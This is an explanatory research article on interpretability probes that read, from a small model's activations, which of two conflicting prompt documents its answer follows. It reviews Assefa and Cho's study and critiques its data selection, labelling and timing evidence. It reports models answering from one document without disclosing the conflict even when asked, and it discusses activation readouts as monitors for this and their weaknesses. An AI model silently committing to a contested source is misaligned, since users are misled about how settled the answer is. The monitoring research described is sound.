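# Reading from a language model's activations which of two conflicting documents its answer uses

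## What it means for a model to choose silently between documents

Language models often answer questions from documents that a person or a search system has placed in the prompt, and those documents sometimes contradict each other. In *Hidden Commitment*, for example, Assefa and Cho (2026) ask a model when Ireland gained independence and supply two long documents. Document 1 gives the year as 1922, and Document 2 gives it as 1985. The model, Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-0.8B, answers from Document 2 without mentioning that Document 1 gives a different date.

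The model's silence about the conflict is a separate problem from its wrong answer, 1985. If the model had answered 1922, the reader would have had the right year but still would not have learned that the documents disagreed. Assefa and Cho ask whether the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the prompt and writes the response, show which document the answer follows. If they do, a system could use them to flag answers that follow one of two conflicting documents without mentioning the conflict.

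### Three events behind one answer

Assefa and Cho separate three events that a deployed system's output does not distinguish: registering that the documents disagree, selecting one of them for the answer, and disclosing the disagreement to the user. When the model registers the disagreement, its internal state differs from what it would have been had the documents agreed, whether or not the response shows it. Selection affects the text, since the answer matches one of the documents, but a reader who has not seen the documents can observe only disclosure.

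The events can occur separately. A model discloses the conflict without selecting a document if it writes that one document gives 1922, the other gives 1985, and nothing in them settles the matter. It does both if it reports both dates and then favours 1922. If it writes only "1985", the conflict may have affected its internal state without appearing in the text, or the model may have made so little use of Document 1 that its internal state never reflected a conflict.

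*Source choice* means which of the conflicting documents the answer follows, and *disclosure* means that the response tells the reader that the documents disagree. A *silent source commitment* occurs when a model answers from one of the conflicting documents without disclosure. Assefa and Cho observe this even when the prompt asks for disclosure. The definition applies whether or not the model registered the conflict, so it covers both ways the model could have arrived at the bare "1985". It also does not imply that the model intended to conceal anything. Assefa and Cho test the hypothesis that the residual stream, the model's running internal state, encodes source choice and disclosure separately, so that one could read the choice from it even when the response does not disclose the conflict.

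### Retrieval and the kinds of conflict

Conflicting documents are a practical concern mainly because of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A typical RAG system searches a collection, such as the web or an organisation's files, for passages relevant to the question, then adds them to the prompt from which the model writes its answer. This brings in new information without changing the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. Xu, Qi and colleagues point out in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) that this makes some conflict inevitable, because the model still has what it learned in training.

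Retrieved pages also conflict with one another. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected up to ten Google results for each of a set of questions with a single factual answer. They asked annotators whether different pages, each read on its own, led to different answers, and found that this happened for about a quarter of the questions. A search for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, for example, returned 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s. The estimate is somewhat uncertain, since only one annotator judged each question, and when one of the researchers rechecked 50 examples, agreement on whether a conflict existed was 0.615 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

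It can be reasonable to choose between conflicting documents. Liu and colleagues' annotators had to do so many times, and they most often chose the answer that the most pages supported, though this rule can't decide between two documents that each give a different date. Choosing becomes a problem when the model doesn't tell the user about the conflict. Assefa and Cho argue that in medical, legal and civic matters, users may need to know that an answer came from one contested source rather than from settled evidence.

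Xu and colleagues sort knowledge conflicts into three kinds:

- In a *context-memory conflict*, a supplied document contradicts what the model learned in training. A page gives 1985 for Irish independence and the model has learned 1922.
- In an *inter-document conflict*, two supplied documents give incompatible answers to the same question, as in the Ireland case. Xu and colleagues use the wider term "inter-context", which also takes in user prompts and earlier dialogue.
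- In an *intra-memory conflict*, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent. With no documents at all, it might answer 1922 to one phrasing of the question and 1921 to another.

Recent work still uses this division, and borderline cases help clarify it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) concerns agents whose stored memories contradict their stored instructions for carrying out tasks. Despite the word "memory", the study counts this as inter-context conflict, because both pieces of information come from the model's prompt rather than from its parameters. Intra-memory conflict has received much less attention. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) observes that the added context in a context-memory conflict gives some control, which is absent when the inconsistency is entirely inside the model.

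### Why "uses the context" does not identify the document

Researchers have studied context-memory conflict more than any other kind of conflict, usually with the same experiment. The experimenter first asks the question without documents to get the model's *closed-book recall*, the answer it gives from memory. The experimenter then supplies a document that supports a different answer and notes which of the two answers the model gives. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) label their examples this way in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, so each response counts as following either the context or memory.

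That label doesn't help with the Ireland question, because both 1922 and 1985 appear in the prompt and a model that gives either one may be using the context. A *readout* (a number computed from activations) could therefore separate context from memory perfectly without showing which document the answer came from. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of context-memory conflict, suggests that its analysis could also benefit work on the other kinds of conflict. General methods may well carry over, but a readout for conflict between documents needs training examples whose two outcomes are "Document 1" and "Document 2".

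A document that contradicts one model's memory may agree with another's, so Xu and colleagues consider it crucial to select test questions that fit the knowledge of the model under test. A conflict between two documents is present in the text regardless of the model, but memory can still affect the answer. If a model learned 1922 in training, it might give that year because Document 1 contains it, because of its training, or for both reasons, so Assefa and Cho run their questions closed-book as a check.

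### The residual stream and directions in it

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. The vector begins as an embedding that represents the token by itself. Each layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the state of a token after layer $\ell$ is

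$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $a^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block, which moves information between tokens, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Attention lets a date in the middle of Document 2 affect the vector of a token that the model writes much later.

The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. No single entry has a privileged meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. It therefore makes sense to look for information along directions that may run across many entries at once. A *linear direction* is a vector $\hat{v}$ of length one in this space, and the *projection* of a state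 $h$ onto it is the dot product

$$h \cdot \hat{v} = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + \dots + h_d v_d$$

For example, in a stream with only two entries, if $\hat{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$, then the state $(2, 1)$ has projection $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and the state $(-1, -0.5)$ has projection $-0.6 - 0.4 = -1$. The state $(4, -3)$ is longer than either, but its projection is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$ because it is perpendicular to $\hat{v}$. Projection reduces a state to a single number that measures only its component along $\hat{v}$.

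A *source-choice direction* separates the model's states when it answers from Document 1 from its states when it answers from Document 2. Assefa and Cho orient theirs so that answers from Document 2 should project higher. The model has one state for every token at every layer, so the experimenter must choose which states to read. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, so a 20-token response has 480 states. An obvious choice is the states at the *decision tokens*, the response tokens that state the chosen answer, such as those that spell out "1985".

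### Probes and how to score them

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property, such as whether an answer came from context or memory. The common linear form is logistic regression,

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

in which training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The core of it is again a projection, this time onto $w$. Researchers keep probes this simple on purpose. As *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains, the aim is to read what a state encodes, and a more powerful classifier might learn the task itself. Assefa and Cho take a still simpler route and use the difference between the average states of the two groups. They prefer it to logistic regression because they also use the direction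 for *steering*, which means adding it to the residual stream during generation to see whether behaviour changes.

An accurate probe is weaker evidence than it may appear. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicts between system and user instructions, describes an accurate linear direction as the expected result, on the grounds that a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference internally. This does not quite follow, since a model could encode the difference in a form that no single direction captures. But it is still a good reason to look beyond accuracy, at when the distinction becomes readable and whether something simpler than source choice, such as the order of the documents, would produce the same separation.

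The usual score for a readout is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the readout scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Take four invented answers, with answers from Document 2 as the positive cases:

| Answer | Document it follows | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| A | Document 2 | 2.0 |
| B | Document 2 | 0.5 |
| C | Document 1 | 0.8 |
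| D | Document 1 | −1.0 |

Pairing each positive case (A and B) with each negative case (C and D) gives four pairs. A scores above both C and D, while B scores above D but below C. The readout therefore ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. Random ranking would average 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly would give 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If C had a projection of 0.3 instead of 0.8, the AUROC would rise to 1, but a rule that assigned every positive projection to Document 2 would still misclassify C. Using the readout for decisions therefore requires choosing a threshold separately, in this example between 0.3 and 0.5. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that most alarms are correct. When the cases of interest are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even if only a small fraction of the other cases trigger them.

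The approach grew out of work on conflicts between a model's context and its memory. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream to predict whether a model would answer from the supplied text or from what it had memorised. A follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), also used probes to detect these conflicts. In 2026 Assefa and Cho extended the idea to conflicts between two documents and added disclosure as a second property to read from the activations.

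## Building the readout: conflict examples, labels and direction

To build a source-choice readout, a researcher needs questions with conflicting documents, a label for which document each answer follows, and the residual states the model computed as it wrote each answer. The direction is a short calculation on those states. Many of the decisions that affect the result come earlier, when the researcher picks questions and discards answers that are hard to label.

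Assefa and Cho run the procedure on two small models. Their main model is Qwen3.5-0.8B, and they use Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model from Google, to check whether the result transfers. Some of Qwen's layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens instead of attending to each one separately. These layers still add their output to a residual stream, so the same method works on both models. Small models make it practical to try every layer, though Assefa and Cho acknowledge that larger ones may spread the competition between sources over different layers.

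The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists Assefa and Cho's paper for 2026 but doesn't state whether it was part of the main conference or a workshop, where review is usually lighter. A workshop seems somewhat more likely, because the paper's page address has a different form from those of the main-conference posters in *icml 2026*, a Hugging Face dataset of the conference's papers. However, the footer in the paper's PDF refers to the ICML proceedings, so the paper's status is unconfirmed.

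### The conflict examples

The questions come from FaithEval, a benchmark from Salesforce AI Research that tests whether models stay faithful to the documents they receive. Its "inconsistent" portion pairs each question with two documents that give different answers. Each item also lists *aliases*, the accepted ways of writing each answer, so that "USA" and "United States" can count as the same answer.

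FaithEval designates one answer as truthful and the other as misleading. In the original order, Document 1 appears always to be the truthful one, because Assefa and Cho's instructions to their automated judge list the truthful aliases under Document 1. If a direction were learned from that order alone, the data could not show whether it separated true answers from false ones or the first position from the second. Assefa and Cho therefore run each question twice, once with the documents in each order. The labels are based on position, so the truthful document becomes Document 2 after the swap.

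They take 500 questions and split them into 128 for training, 32 for validation and 340 for testing. The training questions determine the direction, the validation questions determine the layer and token position, and the test questions give the final score. Both runs of a question always stay in the same part. If one run were in training and the other in testing, the test row would share its documents and candidate answers with a training row, and the readout might benefit from that overlap. (A *row* here is one question in one document order, together with the model's response.)

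The prompt tells the model to answer from the context and, if the context conflicts with known facts, to resolve the conflict explicitly. This wording probably encourages the model to pick an answer, and it also invites it to draw on its memory. For their disclosure experiments, Assefa and Cho instead tell the model to report any mismatch between the documents.

The model writes at most 96 tokens per response at temperature 0, meaning it always takes the most probable next token. The same prompt therefore always produces the same response, which makes the results easy to reproduce but gives each prompt only one label. If a researcher sampled several responses to the same prompt at a higher temperature, the model might answer from Document 1 in some and from Document 2 in others. Any difference between the states in those two groups could not come from the prompt.

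### Labelling the answers

A program labels each response by checking its answer span, the part that states the answer, against both documents' alias lists. If the span matches only one document's list, the response gets that document's label. If it matches both lists or neither, or if the program cannot find an answer span, Assefa and Cho treat the response as unresolved and leave it out.

In the Irish example, the response "Ireland gained independence in 1985" gets the label Document 2. The response "either 1922 or 1985" is unresolved because it matches both lists, and "in the mid-eighties" because it matches neither, though a human reader would attribute it to Document 2.

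This rule is easy to apply and check, but it means the readout is trained mainly on answers that give a single candidate, which are also the answers least likely to mention the conflict. In a separate audit of 1,443 of Qwen's answers, Assefa and Cho found that 33.9% mentioned the candidate that the model had rejected. Many of these may still keep their label, because their answer span contains only one candidate. But the rule would drop "1922 or 1985, more likely 1922", even though that answer follows Document 1.

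In the original order, all 500 rows were usable. After the swap, 381 were usable, of which 184 followed Document 1 and 197 followed Document 2, and the remaining 119 were unresolved. Since no original-order row was lost, subtraction gives the number of swapped rows in each part:

| Part | Questions | Usable rows, original order | Usable rows, swapped order | Total rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 128 | 128 | 107 | 235 |
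| Validation | 32 | 32 | 22 | 54 |
| Test | 340 | 340 | 252 | 592 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 381 | 881 |

### Signs of selection in the original order

All 500 original-order rows are usable, and exactly 250 answers come from each document, which is suspiciously clean. Elsewhere in the study, Assefa and Cho report 1,386 usable rows, apparently from a pool of 1,500. A random draw of 500 from that pool would contain about 38 unusable rows, and the chance of drawing none is negligible. The even split would also be unusual, since 500 random questions would produce it only about 4% of the time if the model favoured neither document overall.

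The most likely explanation is that Assefa and Cho chose the 500 questions after seeing how Qwen answered them in the original order, keeping questions with clear answers and an equal number of answers from each document. They describe doing something similar to build the balanced pool of 1,350 rows for another experiment. Gemma's training rows contain 163 answers from Document 2 and only 75 from Document 1, which is consistent with the questions having been chosen to balance Qwen's answers.

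Balancing the two groups does little harm, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common each group is. Selecting for clear answers matters more, because it means the original-order rows can't be used to estimate how often the model gives an answer that the alias rule can't label. The swapped rows are more informative, since the selection could affect them only indirectly, and 24% of them were unresolved. In the larger pool the loss was about 8%. The difference may be due to the swap's effect on Qwen's answers, or to the two experiments defining "usable" differently.

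Dropping the unresolved rows probably raises the AUROC, because an answer that hedges between two dates is likely to have a less distinct internal state than one that gives a single date. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the 88 unresolved test rows actually followed one document or the other, split evenly, and the readout ranked them no better than chance. If the 592 labelled rows were also split evenly, Qwen's reported test AUROC of 0.9945 would fall to about 0.87 over all 680 rows. That assumption is pessimistic, and some unresolved answers have no correct label because they favour neither document. A deployed readout would still score those answers, so a fuller evaluation would report where the unresolved answers fall between the two groups.

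### Calculating the direction

Let $T_i$ be the tokens to read in usable row $i$, such as its decision tokens, and let $h_{i,t}^{(\ell)}$ be the state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$. Averaging over the chosen tokens reduces the row to one vector:

$$\bar{h}_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|T_i|} \sum_{t \in T_i} h_{i,t}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $|T_i|$ is the number of tokens in the set. If the tokenizer splits "1985" into four digits, the average is taken over four states. For a two-token name it is taken over two, and the resulting vector is the same size.

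Next, let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the training rows whose answers follow Document 1 and Document 2. The average vector for each group is

$$\mu_1^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_1|} \sum_{i \in D_1} \bar{h}_i^{(\ell)} \qquad \mu_2^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_2|} \sum_{i \in D_2} \bar{h}_i^{(\ell)}$$

and the source-choice direction is their difference, rescaled to length one:

$$\hat{v}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\mu_2^{(\ell)} - \mu_1^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \mu_2^{(\ell)} - \mu_1^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

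The readout for a new answer is the projection $s = \bar{h}^{(\ell)} \cdot \hat{v}^{(\ell)}$. Subtracting $\mu_1$ from $\mu_2$ makes answers from Document 2 project higher on average. Averaging the states and then projecting gives the same score as projecting each token's state and then averaging, so a researcher can look at the projections token by token to see where in the answer the score comes from.

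Suppose that the residual stream has only two entries, and that the average state is $(2, 3)$ for answers from Document 2 and $(-1, -1)$ for answers from Document 1. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A new answer with state $(1, 2)$ then has the projection

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$$

We interpret this number by comparing it with the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. The Document 2 average projects to $1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6$ and the Document 1 average to $-0.6 - 0.8 = -1.4$, so the midpoint is 1.1. Since 2.2 is above the midpoint, the new answer is classified as Document 2. A state of $(3, -1)$ projects to 1.0, which is positive but still classified as Document 1 because the cutoff is the midpoint rather than zero.

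The midpoint rule is equivalent to assigning each state to the nearer average. The state $(1, 2)$ is about 1.4 from $(2, 3)$ and about 3.6 from $(-1, -1)$, so comparing distances also assigns it to Document 2.

### Mean difference or logistic regression

The weight vector $w$ of a logistic regression differs from the mean difference because it takes into account how the states vary within each group. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the entries vary together, the ideal logistic regression weights satisfy

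$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_2 - \mu_1)$$

If the entries vary independently and by equal amounts, $\Sigma^{-1}$ only rescales the vector and the two methods give the same direction. Otherwise, logistic regression gives less weight to noisy entries and can use one entry to cancel the noise in another.

For instance, suppose answers from Document 2 have an average state of $(1, 0)$, answers from Document 1 have an average state of $(-1, 0)$, and an unrelated feature of the prompt adds the same number to both entries. An answer from Document 2 with $-3$ added has state $(-2, -3)$, and an answer from Document 1 with $2$ added has state $(1, 2)$. The mean difference points along the first entry, so using it as the readout gives scores of $-2$ and $1$, which are in the wrong order. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the added number and gives $1$ and $-1$, which are in the right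 order. Logistic regression could learn this subtraction from enough data.

The subtraction is less attractive for steering, however. Adding a vector proportional to $(1, -1)$ to a state would lower the second entry, although that entry is the same on average for both documents. Assefa and Cho therefore prefer the mean difference, which changes only the first entry and moves the state straight from one group's average towards the other's. Their argument is reasonable but does not rule out the alternative. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the study of system and user instructions, steers along directions from logistic regression.

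The amount of data also favours the mean difference here. The residual stream of a model this small has around a thousand entries, several times the number of training rows. Logistic regression with that many weights can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even randomly shuffled ones, so the researcher must add a penalty on large weights and choose its strength. The mean difference has no such setting. It can still reflect chance differences between two groups of about 118 rows, but it cannot be tuned to fit individual rows.

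Logistic regression makes more sense than the mean difference when classification is the only goal and there are many labelled examples. Assefa and Cho elsewhere use a version of it to select individual neurons, with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. For Qwen's source choice, logistic regression could hardly improve the ranking, because the mean difference already orders more than 99% of the test pairs correctly.

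### Choosing the layer and the tokens

The formulas do not specify which layer $\ell$ or which tokens $T_i$ to use. Assefa and Cho repeat the calculation across layers and token positions, including positions before the decision tokens, at the decision tokens and at the start of the response. They fit a direction on the training rows for each combination of layer and position. They keep the direction with the highest AUROC on the validation rows and score it on the test rows.

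| Model | Layer | Tokens | Training rows (Document 2 / Document 1) | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 13 of 24 | Mean over decision tokens | 235 (116 / 119) | 0.9959 | 0.9945 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12 of 26 | Last decision token | 238 (163 / 75) | 0.9897 | 0.9806 |

The two selected layers are near the middle of the model. Both readings come from decision tokens, when the model is already writing its answer, so the scores are limited evidence about any earlier internal choice.

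Picking the best of many combinations tends to inflate the winner's validation score, because some of its lead is luck. The test rows avoid this bias because they aren't used in the selection, and Qwen's score is only slightly lower on them. But the validation set is too small to establish that layer 13 is better than its neighbours. If its 54 rows divide about evenly between the two documents, they form about 730 pairs with one answer from each, and an AUROC of 0.9959 means that three of those pairs are ranked in the wrong order. Another layer could score lower because of a single unusual answer.

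The test score is more reliable. The 592 rows divide about evenly between the two documents, which gives roughly 87,600 pairs of one answer from each, and a score of 0.9945 means about 480 of those pairs are in the wrong order. Many answers could be slightly out of place, or a few could be badly misplaced. A single answer from Document 2 that scored below every answer from Document 1 would account for about 296 wrong pairs. The 592 rows also come from only 340 questions, and the two runs of a question share almost all of their text. A confidence interval should come from resampling whole questions, because treating the rows as independent would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

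It is also worth comparing the readout's AUROC with baselines other than 0.5. *How Language Models Choose Sides* compares its readout with a baseline that uses only metadata about each example. The equivalent for FaithEval would be a classifier given the document order, and perhaps each document's length, but no activations. If that classifier could predict source choice well, the readout's high score would be weaker evidence that reading the residual stream is useful.

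Assefa and Cho also checked Gemma's labels with a judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. They gave it all 1,000 rows, along with excerpts from the documents and both alias lists, and it labeled whether the two documents really conflicted and which one the response followed. The 907 rows that passed this check gave an AUROC of 0.980, almost the same as before. The judge never assigned a response to one document when the program had assigned it to the other.

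This check is weaker than it looks because the judge's instructions included the program's label, which the judge could have just repeated. Assefa and Cho call the 0.980 a held-out score, but the 907 rows can't all be test rows, because 340 test questions in two orders give at most 680. Gemma's 238 training and 61 validation rows fit the same 128/32/340 split as Qwen's, so the 907 most likely include training, validation and test rows, with the AUROC calculated only on the test rows.

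### From a ranking to a decision

A working detector classifies one answer at a time, so it needs a cutoff, which AUROC does not use. If a change of prompt raised every projection in the toy example by 3, the AUROC would stay the same, but the Document 1 average would move from $-1.4$ to 1.6. That is above the old cutoff of 1.1, so the detector would attribute most answers to Document 2. Builders therefore need to recheck the cutoff after changing the prompt, document format or model version, even if the AUROC is unchanged.

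The midpoint between the two group averages is a sensible cutoff when the groups have a similar spread and the two kinds of error are equally bad. The average of all projections is a worse choice when one group is larger, because it shifts toward that group. With Gemma's 163 answers from Document 2 and 75 from Document 1, and the toy averages of 3.6 and $-1.4$, the overall average would be 2.0, while the midpoint is 1.1. Answers from Document 2 that fell between these values would be mislabeled only because more of the training answers used Document 2.

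A builder may instead want to limit one kind of error, for example by attributing no more than 5% of Document 1 answers to Document 2. This takes more validation data than finding a good direction. Qwen's 54 validation rows contain about 27 answers from each document, so a 5% limit would allow only one Document 1 answer above the cutoff. The cutoff would then depend on the one or two highest-scoring Document 1 answers. It may be safer to use two cutoffs and leave answers that score between them unattributed, which could include hedged answers.

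### Long answers, paraphrases and more documents

In the FaithEval experiments, the aliases provide the labels and also help to locate the decision tokens. A deployed system has no alias lists, because nobody has written down the possible answers to a user's question in advance. It doesn't need labels after training, but it still has to find the decision tokens in every new answer. A second model could extract them, but this would introduce additional errors. The builder could also read the activations at a fixed position, such as the last token before the response, if the choice is readable there.

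Averaging works less well on long answers. Suppose 4 tokens in a 40-token answer state the date and project to 3.6, while the other 36 project to 1.1, the midpoint used as the cutoff in the toy example. The average is 1.35, barely above the cutoff, even though the four date tokens are clearly on Document 2's side. A long answer may also take a date from Document 1 and a name from Document 2, in which case no single label is right. The builder would need to split the answer into claims and label and score each one on its own tokens.

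When the conflict concerns a single fact, a longer alias list or a language model acting as judge can handle paraphrases such as "the mid-eighties". Paraphrases are harder to handle when the conflict depends on reasoning. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) presents 1,080 pairs of conflicting texts built from a database of linked facts, and more than half of the conflicts take several steps to see. In one example, the original fact is that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains the municipality of Novo Jardim. The altered version says that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso, which contains Novo Jardim. The two versions don't contradict each other outright, and there is no pair of short answers to match the model's answer against.

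Replacing aliases with a judge only partly solves this. Lee and colleagues scored their experiments by hand because they considered automatic methods, including language model judges, too unreliable. When they tested how well five models could find the conflicts themselves, GPT-4o-mini did best, detecting 83.61% of them but correctly identifying every conflicting location in only 55.00% of the examples. Newer models may do considerably better, but a builder who uses one as a judge should still have people label a sample without seeing the judge's labels, then compare the two sets.

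It is also possible to avoid labelling the model's answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which studies how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones, forces both answers to every yes-or-no question. The experimenters place "Yes" in the conversation as the model's answer, record the residual state at that token, and do the same with "No". The direction for question $q$ at layer $\ell$ is the difference

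$$d_q(\ell) = h_\ell(\text{Yes}; q) - h_\ell(\text{No}; q)$$

averaged over two system prompts. The normalised mean of these differences over many questions gives a shared direction. The layer comes from a separate selection half of the data, much as Assefa and Cho use a validation set.

For the Irish example, a builder could force "1985" and "1922" after the same prompt and subtract the states. Every question would supply one example for each document, leaving no unresolved rows and no imbalance. But the model chose neither answer, so the direction might capture the presence of an answer from Document 2, whatever led to it. Part of each difference would also come from the answer tokens themselves, though averaging over many questions in both document orders would reduce the influence of particular dates and names. The builder would have to test the direction on answers that the model wrote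 freely, some of them labeled, to find out whether it also tracks real choices.

The builder can also design conflicts that a program can judge. *How Language Models Choose Sides* uses 41 pairs of opposing constraints on the response, each with a fixed program that checks whether the response complies. A program could similarly judge conflicts between documents if the builder used only questions whose answers have a strict format, such as dates or numbers. The labels would be dependable, but the readout would need a separate test on the free-form answers that users receive.

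With more than two documents, a single direction from Document 1 to Document 2 can't cover all the possible outcomes. The nearest-average rule extends easily, because the builder can compute an average state for each document position and assign a new answer to the closest one, but this takes more data. Assefa and Cho used about 118 training rows per document, so ten documents at the same rate would need nearly 1,200 usable rows. Running every possible order is impractical, since even five documents have 120 orders, but five rotations are enough to put each of the five in each position once.

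Answers are also harder to label when documents agree with each other. If a search returns three pages and two of them give 1922, the answer "1922" matches both, so an alias label cannot attribute it to either. One solution is to label answers by the group of pages that share them. To find out which page mattered, the builder can remove pages and run the question again. They would have to remove the two agreeing pages together as well as one at a time, because with only one removed, the model could still take 1922 from the other.

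## What can be read before the answer and what only during it

Assefa and Cho's near-perfect score on Qwen comes from the decision tokens, so the readout may predict which document the model will use, or only detect which one it has just quoted. Only a prediction would show that the choice is readable in the residual stream before it appears in the text.

### The label and the state come from the same words

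A language model writes one token at a time. The state at the latest token determines the probabilities for the next one. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and computes new states for it. When Qwen writes "Ireland gained independence in 1985", the state at "in" determines the probabilities for the start of the date. By the usual convention, a token's states start from that token's own embedding, so the model computes the states at each token of "1985" only after picking that token.

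The labelling program assigns the label from the same tokens, by matching "1985" to Document 2's alias list. The states that are supposed to predict the label are therefore computed partly from the text that determines it.

Reading activations during the answer could produce a high score even if the model stored no choice of document. Suppose the answer is "1985" and that date appears only in Document 2. As the model processes the date, an attention layer can attend to its earlier occurrences and copy information about where they were. The resulting state would indicate that the same text appears in Document 2. A direction fitted to such states would separate the answers almost perfectly, and it would work just as well if a person had typed the date. Swapping the order of the documents would not expose the problem, because the matching text and the label would move together.

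Assefa and Cho acknowledge that the readout could be a passive trace of the answer tokens. They respond by looking for neurons that write to the direction and by steering along it. Those experiments test whether the direction influences the answer. They don't show when the choice first becomes readable, partly because the neuron measurements also come from the decision tokens.

Positions before the answer are more informative about timing. Assefa and Cho tried the last token of the prompt and the first token of the response, and they describe both as "much weaker" in Qwen but give no scores. An AUROC of 0.85 would be much weaker than 0.99 and still useful, while 0.55 would be close to useless. The first response token is sometimes part of the answer, as when the whole response is "1985", and sometimes comes before it, as when the response begins with "Ireland" and that token is the same whichever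 date follows.

A weak score at the end of the prompt means that a single direction, fitted to a couple of hundred examples, does not separate the two outcomes well at that token. It doesn't prove that the outcome is still undetermined, because at temperature 0 the prompt fully determines the response. Information about which document the answer will use might lie along different directions for different questions, or at tokens inside the documents, or the model might not compute it until later.

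### Early layers and early tokens

A signal can appear at an early token, before the model writes the answer, or in an early layer, before most of the computation for a given token. Assefa and Cho's timing analysis is about layers.

They use a version of the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to a state from an intermediate layer, as though the remaining layers did not exist. This gives each layer its own set of probabilities for the next token. For 30 items, they compare the first token of each document's answer:

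$$m_t^{(\ell)} = \log p^{(\ell)}(y_2 \mid \text{prefix}_t) - \log p^{(\ell)}(y_1 \mid \text{prefix}_t)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the first tokens of the answers from Document 1 and Document 2, and $\text{prefix}_t$ is the text up to token $t$. Suppose Document 1's answer is Spain and Document 2's is France. If layer 6 assigns a probability of 0.02 to "France" and 0.01 to "Spain", the margin is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A positive margin means that Document 2's answer has the higher probability at that layer. The method works only if the two answers begin with different tokens. If the tokenizer splits dates into digits, 1922 and 1985 both begin with "1", and the margin is zero at every layer.

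Assefa and Cho report the median layer at which each of three signals appears:

| Signal | Median onset (layer) |
|---|---|
| Preference for one answer's first token | 4.5 |
| Source signal in a small set of MLP neurons | 11.0 |
| Source signal from attention alone | 15.0 |

Assefa and Cho had already selected the neurons in the second row because the neurons' activity at the decision tokens predicts source choice. By the layer where these neurons register the source, the model has typically favoured one answer's first token for six or seven layers, so the preference is unlikely to begin in them. This is why Assefa and Cho call their signal a "downstream commitment readout". The layer-13 direction closely tracks the neuron signal, so the same description probably applies to it.

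The 4.5 is the least certain of the three figures. The output step is built for states from the final layer and can give misleading results on states from early ones. A margin at layer 4 might mean only that "France" is a more common word than "Spain". The onset also depends on the threshold for counting a signal as present, which Assefa and Cho do not state.

The late onset for attention is surprising, because attention is one of the main ways information gets from the documents to the answer tokens. A follow-up experiment suggests that attention contributes earlier. Assefa and Cho ran matched pairs of prompts with the documents in opposite orders and copied the output of individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, from one run into the other. Copying a single head's output in layer 11 recovered about 65% of the neuron signal on average. They tested only 14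 pairs and consider the result preliminary. Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers also carry information between tokens, so the documents' content could arrive early even if the signal from attention is late.

A monitor can use a downstream signal because it only has to identify which document the answer follows, not where the preference began. But these onsets are all layer numbers, so we cannot determine from them whether the choice was already readable at the end of the prompt.

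### Evidence from before the answer

In 2024 Zhao and colleagues studied context-memory conflict in Llama3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and found two signals in its activations at the last prompt token. They gave the model each question with a passage that either supported or contradicted the answer it gave without one. One signal showed which kind of passage the model had been given, and a logistic regression could detect it in the middle layers. The regression's accuracy was at chance in the first layers, began to rise around layer 8, reached about 90% at layers 13 and 14, and then declined slightly.

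Zhao and colleagues trained a probe to predict the source, using only questions with a contradicting passage. It kept improving until about layer 16, or layer 17 in some of the other runs. They infer that the model decides which source to use after it detects the conflict. The order of the layers is some evidence for this, but the layer where a linear classifier works best may not be where the model makes the decision. Predicting the source may also be harder than detecting a conflict, and that alone could make the probe peak later.

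The 90% may also overstate how well the model detects a contradiction. In NQSwap, the dataset behind the main results, contradicting passages are made by replacing the answer with another name and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. A probe could gain some accuracy by detecting a name that doesn't fit its surroundings.

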